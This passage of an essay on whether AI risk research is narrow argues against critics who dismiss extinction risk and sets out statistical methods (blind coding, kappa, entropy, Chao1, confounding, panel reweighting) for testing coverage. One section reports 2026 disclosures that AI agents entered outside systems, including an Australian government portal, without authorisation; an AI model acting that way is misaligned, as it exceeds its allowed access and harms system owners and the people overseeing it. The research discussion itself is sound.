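The laws that passed are good evidence that attention to extinction risk hasn't completely displaced attention to other harms. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody can count the bills on bias or surveillance that legislators didn't have time to write.

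### The charge against the critics

Calling a risk speculative is also a framing. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". That description draws attention to the least testable part of the existential risk narrative. Extinction by AI can fairly be called speculative, but engineers can test whether an agent ignores its instructions. A critic who calls both science fiction gives readers a reason to ignore those tests.

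*Nature and the machines* replies to the 2023 editorial, which dismissed existential risk narratives as "fearmongering", and accuses the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. *Big bang, low bar* also objects to the editorial. People check the wiring in a school even if a fire is unlikely, because the consequences would be terrible. But the same reasoning could justify attention to any sufficiently terrible scenario, however weak the evidence for it. The consequences of error are a good reason to investigate a risk, but they don't settle how much money to spend investigating it.

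Many critics also work in the same countries as the people they criticise. Hanna's institute is mainly American, Bender works at the University of Washington, and Mittelstadt and Wachter work at Oxford, which housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. If working in the US or Britain is a reason to suspect a narrative about extinction, it is equally a reason to suspect the distraction argument.

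There are exceptions. El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, disputes the reasoning behind *AI 2027* in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, and Bareis and colleagues work in Switzerland and Germany. A writer's country therefore seems a poor guide to which side they take.

A person's employer is not a much better guide to their position. Swoboda and colleagues list among the critics Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company can evidently benefit from either message, since warnings about the future make its product sound powerful, and dismissing them makes strict limits on powerful models sound unnecessary.

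Both those who focus on extinction risk and those who focus on immediate harms may say little about people in the Global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that even the usual discussion of immediate harms doesn't adequately describe what AI could do there. It points to organised misinformation in Kenya, which predates large language models.

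### Agents in other people's systems

In 2026 several American developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside systems, including an Australian government portal, without authorisation. The hospital case in the first section was invented, but failures of that general kind have now happened, so it is no longer reasonable to treat every account of an AI system exceeding its limits as science fiction.

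The incidents also affected people far from the developers. An Australian official has as much reason as an engineer in San Francisco to ask how an agent got into a government portal, but the best evidence about why it did so is probably in the developer's logs. This weakens the idea that loss of control is only a Silicon Valley concern, and strengthens the case for giving researchers in other countries access to those logs.

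The incidents do not establish that AI could cause extinction. To cause extinction, a system would have to keep acting despite determined efforts to stop it and gain enough power to threaten people everywhere, and entering a portal demonstrates neither. Critics can also reasonably describe these cases as corporate negligence without relying on a theory of superintelligence.

Bender suspects that companies exaggerate their products' power. That suspicion is harder to apply here than to a forecast, because the owner of a system can check its records for signs of an intrusion. The victims also need protection now, so studying these failures addresses a present harm, whatever the researcher believes about extinction.

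## How can one test whether a body of AI risk work is narrow?

A body of work can cover few failure modes, come from few kinds of author, or rest on assumptions that none of its authors question. No single measurement detects all three. A researcher could test for them in this order:

1. Fix the question, the corpus (the set of texts to study) and the result that would count as narrow.
2. Search in several languages.
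3. Have coders record which failure modes each text covers, without seeing who wrote it.
4. Measure how evenly the texts cover the failure modes, and estimate how many are missing.
5. Compare authors who differ in one respect, such as country, and are otherwise alike.
6. Ask groups with a different make-up what the texts leave out.

Without the first step, a critic can always find a corpus that looks narrow and a defender can always find one that looks broad.

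### Fixing the question and the corpus

Because "Is AI risk research narrow?" is too vague to test, a researcher could ask whether journal articles and company reports from 2023 to 2026 cover unequal access to AI as often as loss of control, and whether the answer depends on the authors' country. She should write down which databases, languages and document types she will include, how she will sort failures and authors, and the smallest difference she would consider important. If she publishes the plan with a date, readers can check whether she changed it after seeing the results.

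The countries that seem to dominate AI risk research can depend on the question reviewers ask. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Krieger, Bouder and colleagues, 2024) covered 64 studies of how people perceive the risks of AI built for particular tasks, and found that the publications focus on Asia and North America. Jehn and colleagues searched for work on catastrophic risk and found mostly American and British papers, so neither set of papers can represent AI risk research in general.

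Inclusion rules matter just as much. *AI Risk: Structuring the Debate* (2026), a review of how scholars understand AI risk, kept 81 texts. According to its supplement, it excluded texts that were not in English and texts that list AI risks without discussing what a risk is. The second rule suits a review of a concept, but it would ruin a test of coverage, because a list of risks shows which failures its author considered. Twelve of the 81 titles refer to the EU's AI Act or its draft, and none refers to a Chinese law. The search may explain this better than the authors' nationality does, because the Act sorts AI systems by level of risk and lawyers who discuss it use the word "risk" constantly.

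Despite the English-only rule, the 81 texts include work on Korean legislation, government purchasing in the United Arab Emirates, and newspapers in Belgium, France, Portugal and Spain. But all of this work is written for people who read English, so the rule selects texts by intended reader as well as by language, as it did in the news study by Allaham and colleagues.

A researcher could test how much an English-only rule matters by comparing 300 Brazilian texts in Portuguese, 300 Brazilian texts in English and 300 American texts. If the Brazilian texts in English resemble the American texts more than they resemble the Portuguese ones, then language or intended reader matters more than country, and the English texts are a poor guide to Brazilian concerns.

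Someone who reads the local literature has to choose the search terms in each language, because a literal translation can change what the search finds. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Spanish word *seguridad* both cover "safety" and "security", so a literal search for "AI safety" would bring in far more work on hacking than the English search does.

Reviewers also often find texts by following references or asking authors for suggestions. Slattery and colleagues asked authors whose documents they had already included to recommend more. This is efficient, but people tend to recommend work from their own community, so the corpus can end up with the same outlook as the texts it started from. A researcher can reduce the problem by starting a separate search in each language and community, and recording how she found each text.

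### Coding without seeing the authors

Recording each paper's country in a single column is not enough. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu writes about what governments outside the rich world should worry about, but a Canadian think tank published the paper and Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge in England. Place of work, employer, discipline, funder, language and intended reader each need a column, and so does nationality where authors state it.

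The people who code the texts should not see who wrote them or where the writers work. A coder who expects Californians to write about extinction may read an ambiguous sentence from Berkeley as a warning about extinction, and the same sentence from Nairobi as a warning about unemployment. An assistant should remove names, affiliations, acknowledgements, journal titles and phrases such as "our laboratory in Lagos" from the texts.

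Coders may still recognise an author from the style or the examples. The researcher can check by asking them to guess each text's country after coding it. Suppose there are 200 texts, half from each of two countries. Guessing at random would give about 100 correct answers and would rarely give more than 114. If the coders get more than 114 right, she can check whether the difference between countries persists among the texts they guessed wrong.

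At least two people should code each text, and the researcher should report their agreement after correcting for chance, especially for rare failures. Suppose two coders read 100 texts and each marks five as being about AI welfare, but only two texts are marked by both. They gave the same answer on 94 texts, but they would have agreed on about 90.5 by chance, since both answer "no" nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Despite agreeing on 94 percent of the texts, the coders don't share a clear idea of what counts as AI welfare.

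Language models make it possible to code tens of thousands of texts, but they also make errors. Allaham and colleagues had one author label 300 articles by whether they described an effect of AI, and GPT-4o achieved an F1 score of 0.82 against those labels. Because only one person labeled the articles, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from errors by the model.

A model's coding errors do more harm when they are uneven across groups than when they are merely frequent. Suppose that 50 of 200 texts from each of two countries are about loss of control. If the model finds 48 of them in one country but only 36 in the other, where authors use different terms, it will report 24 percent and 18 percent. The six-point gap would come entirely from the model's errors. A model could easily make this mistake if it learned what "AI risk" means mostly from the best-known English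 texts, and it may also recognise a published paper even with the names removed. People therefore need to hand-code a random sample from each country, employer type and language, and the researcher should report the model's accuracy for each group separately.

### Measuring coverage

Counting how many categories appear at least once is a crude measure, because a category with a single paper counts as much as one with a thousand. Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, takes the shares into account. It measures how hard it would be to guess the category of a randomly chosen text:

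H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is one category's share of the texts, ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty category adds nothing. A text that covers two failures can count as half a text in each category, so that the shares add up to 1.

Entropy is hard to interpret directly, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of categories, e^H, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. Suppose a corpus has five categories with shares of 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0 percent. The entropy terms are about 0.31, 0.32, 0.23, 0.23 and 0, which add up to 1.09, and e^1.09 is about 3. The corpus is therefore about as varied as one split equally among three categories. With 20 percent in each category, the effective number would be 5.

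In the March 2025 edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues give each of the 24 categories' share of all 1,612 risks, from 9 percent for unreliable systems to less than 1 percent for AI welfare. If AI welfare's share is half a percent, the effective number of categories is about 20.5 out of 24. By this measure, the lists as a whole are very broad, although the average document covers only eight categories. But these shares are based on entries in lists, and projects or money could be much more concentrated.

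The same formula works for authors. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues lists 210 experts in seven named regions, but the effective number of regions is about 3.8 because four in five experts came from two of them.

Some failures deserve more research than others, so a high effective number is not necessarily good, and the shares still need to be compared with one of the baselines described earlier. The number also doesn't show which categories are large, so two corpora could both score 3 without sharing any subjects.

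Small samples make a literature look narrower than it is, because they miss rare categories. Twelve texts with one failure each can't show more than 12 effective categories, however varied the literature is. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) describes a correction by Chao and Shen that adjusts the observed shares for the categories the sample probably missed. When comparing 40 Kenyan texts with 2,000 American ones, a simpler precaution is to draw many random sets of 40 from the American texts and calculate the effective number of categories in each.

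The most serious weakness is that the result depends on who drew up the categories. In the invented corpus above, suppose the largest category, with 60 percent, is loss of control. Someone who considers it especially important might divide it into systems that deceive people, systems that copy themselves and systems that resist shutdown. If each gets 20 percent, the effective number rises from 3 to 5.7, even though the texts are the same. Someone who thinks loss of control is a distraction could instead keep it as one category and split discrimination into race, sex, age and disability.

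A risk taxonomy can build in the framing it is supposed to test. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* takes its definition of systemic risk from the EU's AI Act, so it would be reasonable for checking whether research serves the Act but poor for checking whether the Act overlooks something. Chin notes that other taxonomies are based on academic literature, expert workshops, incidents, standards and laws, or government policies. Each basis leaves its own gaps, so the researcher should code the texts with at least two taxonomies that have different bases. If one corpus looks narrower than another under each taxonomy, the choice of categories is unlikely to be the reason.

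### Estimating what is missing

Entropy describes only the categories a researcher has found. Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have seen only some of them. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a list of observed types looks complete, so it is easy to assume that unseen types don't exist. The rarest observed types help indicate how many are missing. If a biologist has seen many species only once, she has probably missed others, but few are likely to be missing if she has seen every species dozens of times.

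The Chao1 estimate expresses this as a formula. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) cites the original 1984 paper by the statistician Anne Chao.

Estimated total = categories seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of categories that appear exactly once and f₂ the number that appear exactly twice. Suppose a researcher finds 24 failure modes, six of them once and four of them twice. The estimated total is 24 + 6²/(2 × 4), or 28.5, so at least four or five failure modes are probably missing.

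*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to collections of music, explains that it requires no assumption about how common the different types are, but gives only a minimum for the number unseen. The share already found is therefore a maximum. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses it this way to estimate how much of the Gregorian chant repertoire scholars have catalogued. In the invented example, the researcher has found 24 of at least 28.5 failure modes, or at most 84 percent.

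The missing failure modes may still account for very little of what people write. A related formula estimates the share of attention already covered as 1 − f₁/N, where N is the number of entries. If the 24 failure modes came from 200 entries, the result is 1 − 6/200, or 97 percent. A critic who says the literature misses at least 15 percent of the failure modes and a defender who says it misses only 3 percent of what its authors discuss could therefore both be right.

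Neither estimate can detect a failure that the sampled community never mentions. The chance of missing a category in n independent entries is (1 − p)^n, where p is the category's share of what that community writes. With 100 entries, the chance is about 3 percent for a share of 1 in 30 and about 90 percent for a share of 1 in 1,000. If the share is zero, the category will be missed however many entries are sampled. The chatbot discussed earlier described toxic local products as safe when it answered in Hausa. If nobody who writes general lists of AI risks has heard of such a case, a larger sample of those lists won't reveal it.

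The formula also assumes that entries are independent, but people who write lists of AI risks read one another's lists. Copying makes a literature look more complete than it is. In the same example, if one later author copies three of the six failure modes that had appeared once, those three now appear twice, so f₁ falls to 3 and f₂ rises to 7. The estimate drops from 28.5 to 24.6, which removes most of the apparent gap even though no new failure modes have been found.

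Finally, coders decide what counts as a category, unlike biologists, who count species that already exist. In the March 2025 repository, the two rarest categories appeared in about two and three of the 65 documents, and none appeared in only one. Chao1 therefore gives a total of 24, which would mean that no categories are missing. But Slattery and colleagues had revised their categories until the list could accommodate the risks in their database, and broad categories absorb the rare entries that the formula uses. To use Chao1 properly, coders have to record each failure in specific terms, count the rare ones, and then merge the failures into larger categories.

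### Does authorship explain the emphasis?

Coverage shows what a literature contains. To find out whether authorship affects that content, a researcher has to compare what different authors write about. Homophily in a co-authorship network can't replace this comparison because it shows only who writes with whom.

Suppose that 60 of 200 papers from country A are about loss of control, compared with 40 of 200 from country B. The shares are 30 and 20 percent. A standard test divides the difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

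z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.3

The 0.25 is the share for both countries combined. If the countries did not really differ, a z this far from zero would occur about 2 percent of the time, so many researchers would conclude that country matters. Suppose they then separate the papers by employer.

| Invented papers on loss of control | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
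| Company authors | 48 of 120 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| University authors | 12 of 80 (15%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

Company authors in country A write about loss of control as often as company authors in country B, and the same is true of university authors. Country A has the higher overall rate only because companies wrote 60 percent of its papers, compared with 20 percent of country B's.

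Country could still affect the literature indirectly, if country A's laws or investors attracted the companies. But the table suggests that moving a university researcher from A to B would not change her subject. The table doesn't show why company authors differ. They may have better access to advanced systems, or different kinds of people may take company jobs. Comparing papers that the same person wrote before and after changing jobs would help distinguish these explanations.

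The result is also less certain than the identical percentages in the table make it look. With 400 papers, the difference between countries after adjusting for employer has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. For company papers alone, the margin is more than 17 points.

Papers aren't independent either, since one laboratory may publish ten on the same subject. Suppose the papers in the example came in groups of ten, each from a single team, with a correlation of 0.2 within each team. The variance would be 2.8 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.2), and z would fall from 2.3 to 1.4. The original difference between the countries would no longer be statistically significant, even before accounting for employers.

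Testing all 24 failure modes at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about one false alarm on average, so the researcher should specify in advance which comparisons matter and correct for the number of tests.

She also can't separate the effects of every attribute at once. Two countries, two kinds of employer, three disciplines and two languages make 24 combinations, so 400 papers would average fewer than 17 per combination, and some combinations would probably be empty. A statistical model can adjust for several attributes together, but it can't compare company authors in two countries if one country has no companies. She may do better to look for cases where the attributes already vary separately, such as one company with research offices on two continents.

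### Asking other people what is missing

Because Chao1 can't detect what a community never mentions, the researcher has to ask people outside it. Allaham and colleagues observe that few risk assessments include independent voices. In the hospital case from the first section, the researcher could ask night clerks, patients, the people who maintain the records, and AI engineers from other countries.

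The groups should answer an open question before they see any list. Someone who first reads 24 categories will tend to suggest a 25th that resembles them. A good question is about experience, for example "When has a computer system made a decision about you that you couldn't understand or change?" People don't need to have heard of AI safety to answer it.

The test also needs a comparison group. Almost any new group will think of something a list omits, so new suggestions alone don't show that the original authors' backgrounds limited them. Suppose 12 hospital workers in Nairobi name seven failures that aren't on the list, and 12 AI researchers in San Francisco, recruited the same way, name six. The list is incomplete, but there is little evidence that its authors' location is the reason. If the San Francisco group named only one, the evidence would be much stronger, especially if several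 more pairs of groups gave similar results.

Someone who doesn't know where a suggestion came from should then decide whether it is new, because a claim that something is missing needs checking as carefully as a claim that the coverage is complete. One Delphi expert wrote that the study needed another type of actor for people subject to AI decisions, such as someone refused a loan. The study already had "affected stakeholders", which it defined as those "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs". The expert may have overlooked this category or thought it too vague.

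### Reweighting a panel

When a panel has already voted, researchers can estimate what a different membership would have said by giving some members' answers more weight. The Delphi panel's four most severe risks had average ratings of 3.49, 3.49, 3.49 and 3.47. About 21 percent of the experts with a recorded region came from outside Europe and North America. If they counted for 50 percent, the average for a risk would change by

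(0.50 − 0.21) × regional gap

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. Suppose experts from elsewhere rated power centralisation, the fourth risk, 0.07 points higher than the others did. Its average would rise by 0.02 and draw level with the top three. Weights based on world population would give experts from elsewhere about 85 percent, and the same gap would put power centralisation first.

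A different panel could therefore easily change which risk ranks first, but the finding that experts consider all four severe would be hard to overturn. Weighting the two groups equally would raise a risk's rating by half a point only if the groups differed by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale.

Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighted sampling and have made their data public. However, neither the contents of their supplement nor MIT's *Delphi findings*, a set of interactive charts, include ratings by region, and nobody seems to have published a reanalysis. Anyone who attempts one will need to check that the public files record where each expert lives. First-round answers would be best, because the experts saw the whole panel's answers before the second and third rounds, and a small minority may have moved towards the majority.

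A reanalysis would also have few experts to compare. The study gives a region for only 211 of the 272 experts: 17 were from Asia, 15 from Oceania, six from the Middle East, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. If 21 percent of those were from outside Europe and North America, there were about 14. The published interval for that risk implies that individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe typically varied by around 20 percentage points. With so few experts and so much variation, a regional gap would have to be about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance, which is large compared with the panel's overall estimate of 16.6 percent.

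Weighting also can't add knowledge that the panel lacks. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population, so weighting by population would give each of the two African experts almost a tenth of the total influence. They might be two economists from the same university, and Wylie's warning that members of a group don't share an essence applies here. The experts chose which risks to rate from a fixed list of 24, so some risks may have had no African rater, and weighting can't reveal risks missing from the list.

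Recruiting more people helps only if they can change the result. Participation is token when organisers invite a few people from an underrepresented group to comment on a finished list, in English and without pay, and then leave the list unchanged. The organisers can still report that 12 countries took part, so it is more informative to record who wrote the questions, who could add or rename categories, and how many suggestions the organisers adopted from each group. Suppose groups in Nairobi and London each made 30 suggestions, and the organisers adopted two from Nairobi and 15 from London. The Nairobi group may have had little influence, or its suggestions may have been less useful. If the organisers didn't know which city each suggestion came from, bias against Nairobi itself would be an unlikely explanation.

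### What would count against narrowness?

The claim that AI risk work is narrow is only worth testing if some result could refute it. A high effective number of categories under taxonomies built on different bases would refute a claim of narrow coverage, provided the shares of research did not differ greatly from the chosen baseline. The repository's effective number of 20.5 out of 24 categories is evidence against narrowness in lists of risks. That evidence would be much stronger if a taxonomy drawn up by other people and counts of projects and spending gave similar results.

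For authorship, the researcher would need to find that authors from different countries or employers have nearly the same priorities once other differences are taken into account. The margin of error has to be small enough to exclude any difference that matters, because a study can fail to detect a real difference. If the true shares were 30 and 20 percent, a study with 200 independent papers from each country would miss the difference about one time in three. If she decided beforehand that a difference of five percentage points would matter, the employer example would need about 1,100 papers instead of 400.

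The best evidence against narrowness caused by shared assumptions would come from the open questions. If groups with very different backgrounds had real power to change the list of failures and added no more new ones than an extra group of insiders did, the original authors' backgrounds would be a poor explanation for whatever was missing. The groups would have to differ in training and work as well as nationality.
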